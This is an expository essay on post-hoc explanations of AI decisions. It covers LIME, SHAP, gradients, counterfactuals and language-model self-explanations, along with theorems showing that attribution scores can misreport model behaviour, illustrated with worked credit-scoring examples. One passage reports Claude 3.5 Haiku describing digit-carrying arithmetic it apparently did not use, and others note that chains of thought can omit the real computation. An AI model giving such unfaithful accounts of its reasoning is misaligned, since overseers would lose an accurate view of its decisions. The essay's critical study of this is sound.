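# Unfaithful and manipulable explanations of AI decisions

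## What post-hoc explanations are and what makes one faithful

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision, produced after the decision and separately from the computation that made it. Machine-learning models now help to decide who gets a loan, what illness a patient has and how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and many of these models are too large for anyone to read. Post-hoc explanations are the common remedy. Some are lists of scores, some describe a change that would have reversed the outcome, and some are paragraphs of prose. People use them to decide whether to trust a decision, dispute it or repair the system behind it, so it matters a good deal whether the explanation matches what the model did.

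Take a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and owes £12,000 on credit cards. The applicant asks why. The bank could reply with any of these:

- Feature scores: income −18, card debt −4, relative to the average applicant.
- A counterfactual: with £10,000 more income you would have received the loan.
- A paragraph from a language model: "Your present income does not leave enough room for the repayments alongside your existing commitments."

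Each can accompany the same refusal, and none of them is the calculation that produced it.

Now suppose the bank's model gives two points for every £1,000 of income, subtracts one point for every £1,000 of card debt, and requires 68 points to pass. The applicant gets 60 − 12 = 48 and fails. Nobody needs a separate explanation of that rule, because anyone can do the sum. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such a system a glass-box model, meaning that its designers wrote out the decision logic explicitly and kept it small enough for people to follow. They prefer glass-box models where these are feasible, but nobody knows how to build a large language model that way, which often leaves post-hoc methods as the only tools. Claims that a model is readable by design also need checking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give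 the example of attention mechanisms, the parts of a language network that weight some words above others. Researchers treated attention as readable until later experiments cast doubt on that.

Researchers in this field use terms loosely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses "interpretability" for a property of the model, "explanation" for any sort of justification, and "attribution" only for splitting one prediction into a contribution from each input feature. The −18 and −4 are a feature attribution. Where do such numbers come from if the bank's rule is hidden or too big to write down?

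### LIME: a line through one neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted a method for any classifier at all, including one they could only query from outside. Their method, LIME, gives up on describing the whole model and describes its behaviour near a single case. For a program that sorts newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christianity", it works like this:

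1. LIME turns the post into a row of on/off switches, one per word. (For an image, each switch controls a patch of similar pixels.)
2. It turns some of the switches off at random, many times over. Each altered copy is an artificial input, and it may look like nothing the model meets in use: a post with half its words gone, a photograph with grey holes.
3. It feeds every copy to the model and records the output.
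4. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. It fits a linear formula to the weighted outputs, with only a handful of words allowed in. The coefficients of those words are the explanation.

As an objective to minimise, with $f$ for the black box and $g$ for the linear formula:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\;\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is the same copy written as switches. The sum is the squared error between the model and the line. The weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the copy and the original grows, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any formula with more than $K$ words, so it acts as a hard cap.

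The method is fast for small models. In 2016, using 5,000 altered copies, a laptop could explain one output from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds, though an image network took around ten minutes. Its inventors acknowledge two limits. If the model's output bends sharply even close to the case, no line will fit it well. The switches also restrict what an explanation can express. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no combination of present and absent patches can capture its response to the sepia tone.

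### Shapley values and the baseline

A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction with a starting value plus one number per feature. They proposed three conditions for these explanations. The numbers should add up exactly to the model's output (local accuracy). A missing feature should get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, regardless of the other features, its number should not fall (consistency). Only one set of numbers meets all three conditions, and it comes from a formula Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee named the resulting family of methods SHAP.

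For a model with $d$ features, which together form the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The fraction looks worse than it is. Let the features arrive one at a time in random order, note how far the output moves when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all the orders.

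$v(S)$ is difficult to calculate because a credit model usually can't process an application with the income left blank. The method has to fill the gap from a baseline, the reference input or set of inputs with which it compares the case. Lundberg and Lee start from the model's average output. A common shortcut for estimating the partly known cases is to fill the gaps with values from the data as if the features were independent of one another. The filled-in applicants are again artificial inputs, which can make a score misleading even if no one has tampered with it.

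Under that assumption, a feature's contribution in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average: $\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i])$. Suppose the bank's average applicant earns £39,000 and owes £8,000, which is worth 70 points. Then income contributes 2 × (30 − 39) = −18 and debt contributes −1 × (12 − 8) = −4, and 70 − 18 − 4 gives the applicant's 48. If the same person is instead compared with others in the same income band, who on average earn £31,000 and owe £5,000 (57 points), the contributions become −2 for income and −7 for debt. Debt is now the main reason for the refusal, although the rule and the decision have not changed.

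Averaging over orders starts to matter once features interact. Imagine a different bank, whose model refuses only when low income and high debt occur together. Write $x_1=1$ for low income and $x_2=1$ for high debt, so that $f=x_1x_2$ and a refusal is a 1. The applicant is at (1, 1). Take as baseline a person at (0, 0), with a good income and little debt. Knowing one fact about the applicant leaves the output at 0, and knowing both raises it to 1:

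$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12\,[v(\{\text{income}\})-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12\,[v(\{\text{income, debt}\})-v(\{\text{debt}\})]=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=\tfrac12$$

Debt gets the other half by the same calculation. If the baseline is instead (1, 0), someone equally poor but with little debt, then adding the debt alone changes the output from 0 to 1. Income now gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0, and debt gets 1. Sarpong and Commey use this product function as their running example and conclude that neither answer is mistaken. Each baseline gives a different comparison, so a reader can't tell what a score means without knowing its baseline.

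Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for all $2^d$ subsets of its $d$ features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression but drops the complexity penalty and replaces the closeness weights with weights chosen so that the fitted coefficients are Shapley values.

### Gradients and saliency maps

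LIME and Kernel SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs. For anyone with access to a neural network's internals, it is quicker to compute the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as one input value changes by a tiny amount. A saliency map shows the gradient for every pixel of an image as a heat map, brightest where a small change would move the score most. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. But a gradient describes only how the model behaves very close to a given case. If a credit score rises with income up to £60,000 and then levels off, an applicant on £80,000 has an income gradient of zero, even though income may be what got them the loan. Researchers call this saturation. Integrated Gradients addresses it by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the case, so that the scores sum to the difference between the model's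 outputs for the two. This method again requires choosing a baseline.

### Counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model gave one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have given another if those values had been different and everything else the same. An example is "With £10,000 more income, you would have been approved." Such an explanation does not divide credit among features. Ideally, it describes the "closest possible world", meaning the smallest change that produces the better outcome.

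Under the one-line rule, £10,000 more income brings the applicant to exactly 68 points. Clearing the whole card debt gives only 60, which is not enough, but clearing it and earning £4,000 more would be. The same refusal therefore has several true counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues think a varied set is often more useful than the single nearest one, because some changes are out of a person's reach. They also consider counterfactuals practical because a company can supply one without disclosing its algorithm, since it describes how the decision depends on outside facts and not the model's internal logic.

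### Reasons in words

Unlike a credit-scoring formula, a language model can write its own account of why it gave an answer. This account is called a self-explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) collected self-explanations with a prompt that told the model to copy an answer from a document and then explain it in one to three sentences. In a chain of thought, the model instead writes its reasoning text before its answer.

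Order matters because a language model produces text piece by piece and takes what it has already written as input for the next piece. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on AI in mobile networks, puts the point in symbols. With a question $x$, a reasoning text $t$ and an answer $y$, the model's probabilities factor as

$$p(t,y\mid x)=p(t\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,t)$$

and the answer is conditional on the reasoning text. For an explanation $e$ that follows the answer, the matching expression is $p(y\mid x)\,p(e\mid x,y)$, where $e$ plays no part in the term for the answer. A self-explanation reports on an answer. A chain of thought may help to make it.

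*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) explains that written reasoning can give a model extra computing steps and a lasting memory, but that later computation can ignore what is written. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite a model that miscalculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 instead of 13, then continues with 13 without mentioning the error, so some of the work happened outside the text. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the work happens outside the text in general. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one method, which is to plant a hint in the prompt and separate the part of its effect that reaches the answer through the chain of thought from the part that bypasses it.

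Some researchers don't distinguish between the two kinds of text. Moshkovitz and colleagues list chain of thought among post-hoc methods, and Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, count it as a form of self-explanation. Both labels obscure the one difference that matters for trust, which is whether the text influenced the answer. Asking a language model for a self-explanation can even change its answer, and Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the model generates the explanation by the same process that produced the answer, without access to information about how that process went.

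Many researchers nonetheless read chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and it identified 217 that based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text accurately describes the model's computation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was right or the explanation was faithful.

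A faithful explanation can look absurd if the model relies on something irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a newsgroup classifier that was 94% accurate on held-out posts, and it picked out words including "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words have nothing to do with religion, but the classifier had learned to rely on them. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. LIME highlighted the snow, which exposed the flaw. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and 3 trusted it afterwards.

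The opposite case is a self-explanation that sounds right but is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. The model did part of the work using something like a lookup table, with an entry for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is believable because children learn that method at school. Barez and colleagues classify this as a failure of chain of thought, but the model gave the description on request after answering, so it is better evidence about self-explanations.

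Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in legal decisions. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A more convincing explanation gives the judge less reason to look further. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), language models make such explanations easier to produce because their training favours text that people find convincing.

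Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for a chain of thought to be fully faithful. Each step must matter to the conclusion (causal relevance), and the conclusion must depend on the steps (causal dependence). The text must disclose every critical cause (completeness), though it need not describe every internal operation. The reasoning must also be correct by the standards of its field (soundness). Barez and colleagues call all four conditions necessary, yet they concede that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly. An accurate account of bad reasoning is faithful, as the snow example shows, and an overseer would want to see it.

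It is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful because the model's true reasoning is usually unknown. Small models are an exception. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any case, so they knew which features LIME should find, and it recovered over 90% of them. For larger models, asking people to rate explanations doesn't test faithfulness, because ratings measure plausibility. Checking whether people work better with explanations than without doesn't test it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions even though every highlight is meaningless.

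That leaves indirect tests, such as deleting the words an explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that many such tests for language models compare outputs with other outputs, and so measure whether a model is consistent with itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that deleting a comma can change a language model's answer, so it is hard to say what a changed answer proves. These are fair objections to any single test score, but they do not make faithfulness meaningless. Since no approximation is ever fully faithful, it seems sensible to ask, as Jacovi and Goldberg propose, how faithful a method is for a particular model and particular inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

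### What overseers want from an explanation

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on what its user wants from it. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, eighteen wanted to debug a model, and only three mentioned complying with regulations. Twenty also wanted to enhance trust, which a plausible explanation can do even if it is unfaithful. Eight of the 34 either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

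People who oversee an AI system check, contest or correct its decisions, and one thing they want is to predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests faithfulness by whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. LIME similarly uses a line to approximate the model near one case. An explanation can do well on this test and still omit a factor that only occasionally affects the model's answers.

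The refused applicant has different needs, which Wachter and colleagues list as understanding the decision, having grounds to contest it, and knowing what to change next time. An applicant whose file shows the wrong salary can use the counterfactual immediately, provided the model actually responds to income as described.

An auditor looking for discrimination is the hardest to satisfy, because the explanation may leave out what matters to the auditor. Suppose the bank's model also takes points off for living in certain postcodes. The explanation that £10,000 more income would have secured the loan can still be true, but the auditor learns nothing about the postcodes from it.

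## Why a feature's score can misreport how a model uses it

An applicant who sees "income −18" beside a refusal will probably conclude that low income counted against them and a higher income would help. That is correct under the bank's one-line rule. But the score compares the applicant with people who earn £39,000 on average, while the applicant wants to know what would happen at £31,000. The answer to either question gives the answer to the other if the model follows a straight line. If the model curves, raising the applicant's income to £31,000 could hurt them even though the score suggests it would help.

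Imagine two banks that score applicants on income alone. Both explain their decisions against the same baseline, half of it people on £20,000 and half people on £40,000. Each bank's model draws straight lines between these points:

| Income | Points at Bank A | Points at Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 40 | 100 |
| £30,000 | 60 | 60 |
| £40,000 | 100 | 40 |

At both banks, the baseline average is 70 and an applicant earning £30,000 gets 60, so income receives a score of −10. But an extra £1,000 of income would raise the applicant's result by four points at Bank A and lower it by two at Bank B. Income can receive the same score despite these opposite effects even if neither bank is hiding anything. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give −10, as does any other method whose scores must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average, because income is the only feature.

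### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem affects every method with two properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its scores sum to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. With $\mu$ for the distribution of baseline inputs,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(f,x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

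This is the condition that Lundberg and Lee called local accuracy. A method is linear if adding models together adds their scores together:

$$\phi_i(\alpha f+\beta g,\,x)=\alpha\,\phi_i(f,x)+\beta\,\phi_i(g,x)$$

If a credit model adds a term for income to a separate term for debt, SHAP and Integrated Gradients therefore take the income score from the income term and ignore the other. Both properties sound like virtues, and both methods have them. (SHAP here means the usual version, which fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones.)

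Now consider what someone might do with the scores. They want to know whether the output rises, falls or stays put when a feature changes a little. Take the yes-or-no version, "does it rise?", and suppose the user has some rule for answering it from the scores, such as "yes if the score is positive". Two numbers describe how good the rule is. Its sensitivity is how often it answers yes when the output does rise, and its specificity is how often it answers no when the output does not. Bilodeau and colleagues ask what a rule can guarantee across all the models the user might be facing, so both numbers refer to the worst model of the relevant kind. Their result is that, for any rule that relies on a complete and linear method,

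$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A person can do equally well without looking at the scores. Someone who says yes at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%, which meets the bound exactly. Choosing a cleverer threshold or combining the scores of several features doesn't help.

The theorem assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave one way near the case and another way further off. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Otherwise the score would compare the case only with nearby inputs, and it would carry some information about local behaviour.

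The proof generalizes the two banks:

1. Pick two opposite behaviours near the case, for instance an output that rises with income and one that falls.
2. Keep each model as it is near the case, and raise or lower its outputs further away, where some of the baseline inputs lie. This moves the baseline average, and so the score, while the local behaviour stays the same.
3. Continue until both models give income the same score.
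4. A rule that sees only the score must treat the two models alike. If it answers yes with probability $p$, it is right about the rising model with probability $p$ and right about the falling one with probability $1-p$. The two guarantees cannot add up to more than 1.

The same argument works for several features when the model is a sum of one-feature terms. Linearity allows each term to be adjusted separately, so models can have the same score for every feature but behave differently locally.

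### A quadratic that misleads by itself

The models in that proof exist to make a point, and a sceptic may doubt that anyone would train one. But very ordinary functions can have the same trouble. Take a model with a single feature, one of a family of polynomials to which a further result of Bilodeau and colleagues applies:

$$f(x)=ax^2-x$$

The case to explain is $x=1$, and the baseline is $+\sqrt{0.6}$ or $-\sqrt{0.6}$, each with probability one half. The squared term averages $0.6a$ over the baseline and the other term averages zero. Completeness then fixes the score:

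$$\phi=f(1)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]=(a-1)-0.6a=0.4a-1$$

The slope at the case, which is what a user asking about small changes wants, is

$$f'(1)=2a-1$$

With $a=1$, the score is −0.6 and the slope is +1. A reader would conclude from the score that the feature lowers the output, and might advise reducing it, even though raising it would raise the output. The score and slope have opposite signs for every $a$ between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time if $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution.

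An explanation that gets the direction right 70% of the time is barely more accurate than a guess that never changes. The slope is negative whenever $a$ is below 0.5, which is about 69% of draws, so a person who always answered "it falls" would be right almost as often without any explanation. The score is negative in more than 99% of draws, so its sign is almost constant.

The size of the score is more informative to someone who already knows the model's form. If they know that the model is $ax^2-x$, and know the baseline, they can solve for $a$ and get the exact slope, $5\phi+4$. A score of −0.6 is then enough to determine the whole model. But if they know only that the model is some smooth function, they can't tell from the same score which way the output moves.

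### What happened with trained networks

A theorem about the worst model in a class does not show how well the methods work on models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on trained neural networks, comparing SHAP and Integrated Gradients with plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many slightly noisy copies of the input.

The experimenters tested the methods on two tasks. In the recourse task, the user wants to know which way to move a feature to get a better output, as the refused applicant does. In the spurious-feature task, the user wants to know whether the model's output responds to a feature at all, as a developer would about the snow behind the wolves, or an auditor about a postcode. The experimenters could query the networks as much as they liked, so they could find the true answers and check how well the scores predicted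 them. They plotted sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, so that a poor choice of threshold couldn't make a method look bad.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than chance. The theorem does not cover the other three methods, because they are not complete. They did better in some comparisons, but not reliably enough to make any of them a safe default. Their advantage makes sense, since they examine the model near the case and the questions are about what happens there. But a gradient covers only a vanishingly small change, and recourse usually involves a bigger one.

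These experiments matter more for practice than the theorem does, because they show that the problem is not limited to contrived models. However, they cover only two tasks and do not establish that SHAP fails at everything people use it for. Sometimes the user wants a comparison with a baseline. For example, SHAP's completeness is useful when an applicant asks why they got fewer points than the average applicant.

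### Linear models, and why they also need care

The theorem does not apply to linear models. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times its distance from the average, so anyone who knows the distance can divide by it to recover the weight. The applicant's score of −18, divided by a distance of −9 (in thousands of pounds), gives the bank's weight of two points per £1,000. The proof requires changing the model's outputs further from the case while keeping its behaviour near the case the same, which is impossible in a linear model because its weights are the same everywhere.

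People who skip the division can still misread the score's sign, which depends on whether an applicant's income is above or below the average. The same bank that gave the first applicant an income score of −18 would give an applicant on £45,000 a score of +12, although both face the same rule and both would gain from earning more. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers often make this mistake. Of the 150 business papers it examined, all of which had used SHAP or LIME, 42% drew conclusions about the world from the scores, such as which features have a positive effect on the outcome.

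Ragodos and colleagues then ran simulations in which they knew the true effects, using a linear relationship as an easy case. The scores typically failed to match even the signs of the effects, and the match got worse as the number of features grew. This happened even when the features were independent and the black box predicted well. Dividing the SHAP scores by each feature's distance from its mean improved the match but didn't fully fix it. Some of the error may come from the black box having learned the relationship imperfectly, because the study compared the scores with effects in the data rather than in the model, but the point about signs applies to the model as well.

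Dividing the score by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline average does not correct for a curved relationship. In the quadratic example, the value is 1 and the baseline average is 0, so the division is by 1 and the score stays at −0.6.

According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations also all assign importance to suppressor variables, which are features with no statistical association with the target. Suppose a bank cares about regular salary, but its forms record only total pay and the year's bonus. A sensible model subtracts the bonus from total pay and gives two points per £1,000 of the remainder. An applicant whose bonus was £5,000 above average gets −10 for "bonus", even if bonuses have nothing to do with repayment. The score accurately describes the model's arithmetic, since the model does use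 the bonus. But the applicant would be wrong to conclude that the bank penalizes bonuses, because the bonus also adds 10 points through total pay and the two effects cancel.

### How much an explanation narrows the possibilities

The quadratic suggests that the value of a score depends on what its reader already knows about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turned that idea into a definition. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of models that the reader considers possible. After seeing the output for case $x_0$, the reader can discard every model that would have given a different output, leaving

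$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

After also seeing the explanation $\mathcal E$, the reader can discard more:

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}$$

An explanation is informative if the set of models that remain possible after reading it is less complex than the set that was possible before. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, a standard measure from learning theory of how well the functions in a set can match labels assigned by coin flips. If an explanation rules out a few models but the remaining functions can still fit random labels just as well, the reader has learned little about how the model behaves in general.

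This rules out some explanations that would pass ordinary tests of faithfulness. For example, repeating the output as its own explanation is perfectly faithful, but it does not narrow the set of models the reader has to consider.

One output and one gradient completely identify a linear model. But Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become uninformative if the model can deviate from a linear function by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. These deviations barely affect the outputs, but they can be steep, so the gradient at any one point may reflect the deviation instead of the underlying linear function. Their proof changes the model only in a tiny region around the case, until the gradient matches, and leaves its outputs on all the sampled points unchanged. The earlier proof by Bilodeau and colleagues instead keeps the model fixed near the case and changes it elsewhere.

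They extend the result to all differentiable functions, and show that SHAP scores are uninformative when the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree. The scores become informative if the reader also knows that the tree is shallow. Gradients become informative if the reader knows that the function's slope and curvature stay within low limits. Gradients are also informative about polynomials whose degree and coefficients have known bounds, but not about polynomials in general. A developer could therefore make an explanation more useful by disclosing such a bound, or by vouching for the explanation across a region around the case.

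Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are meaningless without such additions, but their definition doesn't support so strong a claim. Telling an applicant that £10,000 more income would have reversed the refusal answers their question, even though it may not change the complexity of the remaining models. A gradient likewise gives the exact effect of a vanishingly small change, however rough the model is elsewhere. Their definition does imply that one explanation doesn't justify conclusions about other cases or larger changes without independent grounds for believing that the model is simple enough. This is a problem for post-hoc explanations, since people usually turn to them because the model is not simple.

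### Asking the model directly

To find out whether a model's output rises when income rises a little, a user can raise the income and run the model again instead of interpreting a score. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once a user has defined the task precisely, repeated evaluations of the model can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

Some questions need only one extra query. To find out whether £10,000 more income would have got the applicant the loan, the bank can enter £40,000 and look at the result. Other questions concern an average over many small changes. To find out whether modest increases in income help more than modest decreases, an auditor can repeatedly draw one of each at random, run the model on both and average the differences.

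It is possible to say in advance how many repetitions are enough. If the model's output is a probability, each difference lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the true average difference is at least 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one, the chance that $n$ random pairs give the wrong sign is at most

$$e^{-n(0.05)^2/2}$$

With 3,700 pairs, or 7,400 runs of the model, that is under 1%. LIME's original timing tests used 5,000 altered copies for one explanation, so the amount of computation is similar. But the bound holds for any model, however sharply it bends, and no complete and linear attribution method can offer that. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many features the model has, though it grows with the number of questions and rises quickly if the auditor wants to detect smaller effects. Detecting an average difference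 of 0.01 would take 25 times as many runs.

Direct queries also have drawbacks. The auditor needs access to the model, and someone has to decide what "raise income" means. If only income changes, the altered applicant may be unrealistic, perhaps with a high salary and a job title that never pays it. If other details change too, the result no longer isolates income. An attribution method also depends on such choices, but they are hidden in its settings, whereas a direct query requires the user to make them openly.

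The more serious difficulty is that users often don't know what to ask. An auditor who has never thought of postcodes will not vary the postcode. A list of scores is appealing partly because it might suggest the idea, and that is a reasonable use as long as the auditor then tests it. Ragodos and colleagues recommend much the same approach for research on data, using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to check them. But the auditor may still never think to test a feature whose score is misleadingly low.

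### When features move together

In real data, income is correlated with education, age with savings and postcode with ethnicity, though the examples so far have treated each feature as if it could vary alone. Sarpong and Commey point out that SHAP has two versions, which agree only if the features are independent. The marginal version fills in the unknown features from the baseline regardless of the known ones, while the conditional version uses values that typically accompany the known ones.

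Suppose a bank's records contain both personal income and household income, and the two columns are identical for everyone. The model reads only personal income. Marginal SHAP gives all of the −18 to personal income and nothing to household income. Under conditional SHAP, learning either number reveals the other, so each gets −9, even though the model never reads household income. An auditor checking whether a model reads a protected characteristic would want the marginal version, while one checking whether its decisions track that characteristic through some other feature might prefer the conditional version.

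If the model can use both columns, another problem appears. Training has no strong reason to prefer one over the other, and which one the model ends up relying on may depend on chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026 by three independent researchers, examine what this does to rankings of features by overall importance. Such rankings typically come from averaging the size of the SHAP scores over many cases, so the result concerns a model's general habits and not the explanation of one decision. They want three things from a ranking:

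- It is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model in question relies on it more.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

No ranking of features can be complete, stable and faithful if the possible models include one that relies more on the first of two features and another that relies more on the second. Suppose the two features are personal income and household income. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say personal income. A stable ranking must keep that order for all models, so it is unfaithful to the model that relies more on household income.

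Caraker and colleagues present this as filling a gap left by earlier work. Bilodeau and colleagues had proved a theorem about what a user can infer from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues misread it as proof that no method can have both properties, although SHAP does.

The new theorem's logic is sound but short, so its importance depends almost entirely on how often its condition holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it holds whenever features are correlated and training involves some randomness, with each order of the two features occurring half the time. But correlation alone does not guarantee this. Their argument also assumes that the two features are interchangeable, so that swapping the columns would leave the data the same in every relevant respect, including how each column relates to the outcome. Suppose repayment depends on personal income,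 and the second column is only a noisy copy of it. The two are highly correlated, but with enough data a reasonable training procedure will consistently produce models that rely more on income. Caraker and colleagues also acknowledge that they have only an informal proof that exact ties almost never happen.

In their lending example, a credit model's inputs include annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which have a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.85 in absolute value. They suggest that SHAP could name each as the main driver in about half of 20 retrainings. That could happen, but the two inputs measure different things, and one may simply predict repayment better. If two features are near-duplicates, which one ranks higher is close to a coin flip. If they are merely related, the ranking will be somewhere between a coin flip and a settled order, depending on how large the real difference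 between them is compared with the random variation between training runs.

How lopsided the scores become also varies with the type of model. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. If the first tree happens to split on personal income, it uses up much of the signal that the two columns share, and later trees have less reason to turn to household income. Caraker and colleagues derive a formula for how far the first feature gets ahead. For a correlation of $\rho$, its importance exceeds the other's by a factor of

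$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.26. In 30 training runs with different random seeds, the actual ratio at that correlation was 1.99 for trees with a single split, 1.30 for trees three levels deep and 1.90 for trees six levels deep. At a correlation of 0.3, where the formula predicts only 1.10, trees ten levels deep reached 2.23. The researchers call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction, but even that seems generous, since it can be too high or too low. The qualitative contrast with other models is more convincing. Lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes weights to zero, tends to keep one of two duplicate features and drop the other. A random forest grows its trees independently, so chance differences between trees tend to even out.

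Caraker and colleagues used the Lean 4 proof checker to verify 305 theorems and lemmas, many of them small steps. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the premises, but it can't show that a bank's data satisfy the premises. As evidence about real data, they offer a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% of which had unstable attributions. They consider this a lower bound because the survey had limited power to detect mild instability. The survey is better evidence that retraining often reshuffles importance rankings than it is for their stronger claim that reshuffling is inevitable wherever features are correlated.

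Their remedy is to train many models, average the importance scores and report a tie when two features come out about equal. They report that fewer than 1% of comparisons flip with 25 or more models. Ragodos and colleagues also got promising results from averaging explanations over several accurate models. Averaging helps a bank describe what its training procedure generally learns from the data, but it is less useful to the refused applicant, because only one of those models made the decision, and that model may have relied heavily on one of two features that are tied in the average.

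## How an explanation can change while the model's decisions stay the same

When retraining changes which feature a credit model relies on, its explanations change too. But two models that make the same decision about every applicant can also get different explanations. This can happen because LIME and SHAP compute explanations partly from a model's outputs on artificial inputs, and those outputs can be anything without affecting its decisions about real people.

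Some artificial inputs describe people who could not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census records, in which SHAP keeps one fact about a person ("never married") and fills in another from someone else's record ("husband"). The model's output for this combination counts towards the scores, but the model was never trained to produce a sensible output for it, because the training data contain no such person.

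### Two models that agree about everyone

Suppose a bank records two yes/no facts about each applicant: whether they belong to an ethnic minority ($x_1$) and whether they live in a certain district ($x_2$). The two facts match for every applicant, with half at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). A model that uses only ethnicity and refuses everyone with $x_1=1$ therefore refuses the same applicants as a model that uses only the district and refuses everyone with $x_2=1$.

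Now explain the refusal of an applicant at (1, 1), writing 1 for a refusal and using all the bank's applicants as the baseline. Marginal SHAP ignores the match when it fills in an unknown feature, so it sometimes asks about a minority applicant from outside the district, (1, 0), or a majority applicant from inside it, (0, 1). The average outputs are:

| What SHAP treats as known | Model that reads ethnicity | Model that reads district |
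|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ethnicity only | 1 | 0.5 |
| District only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

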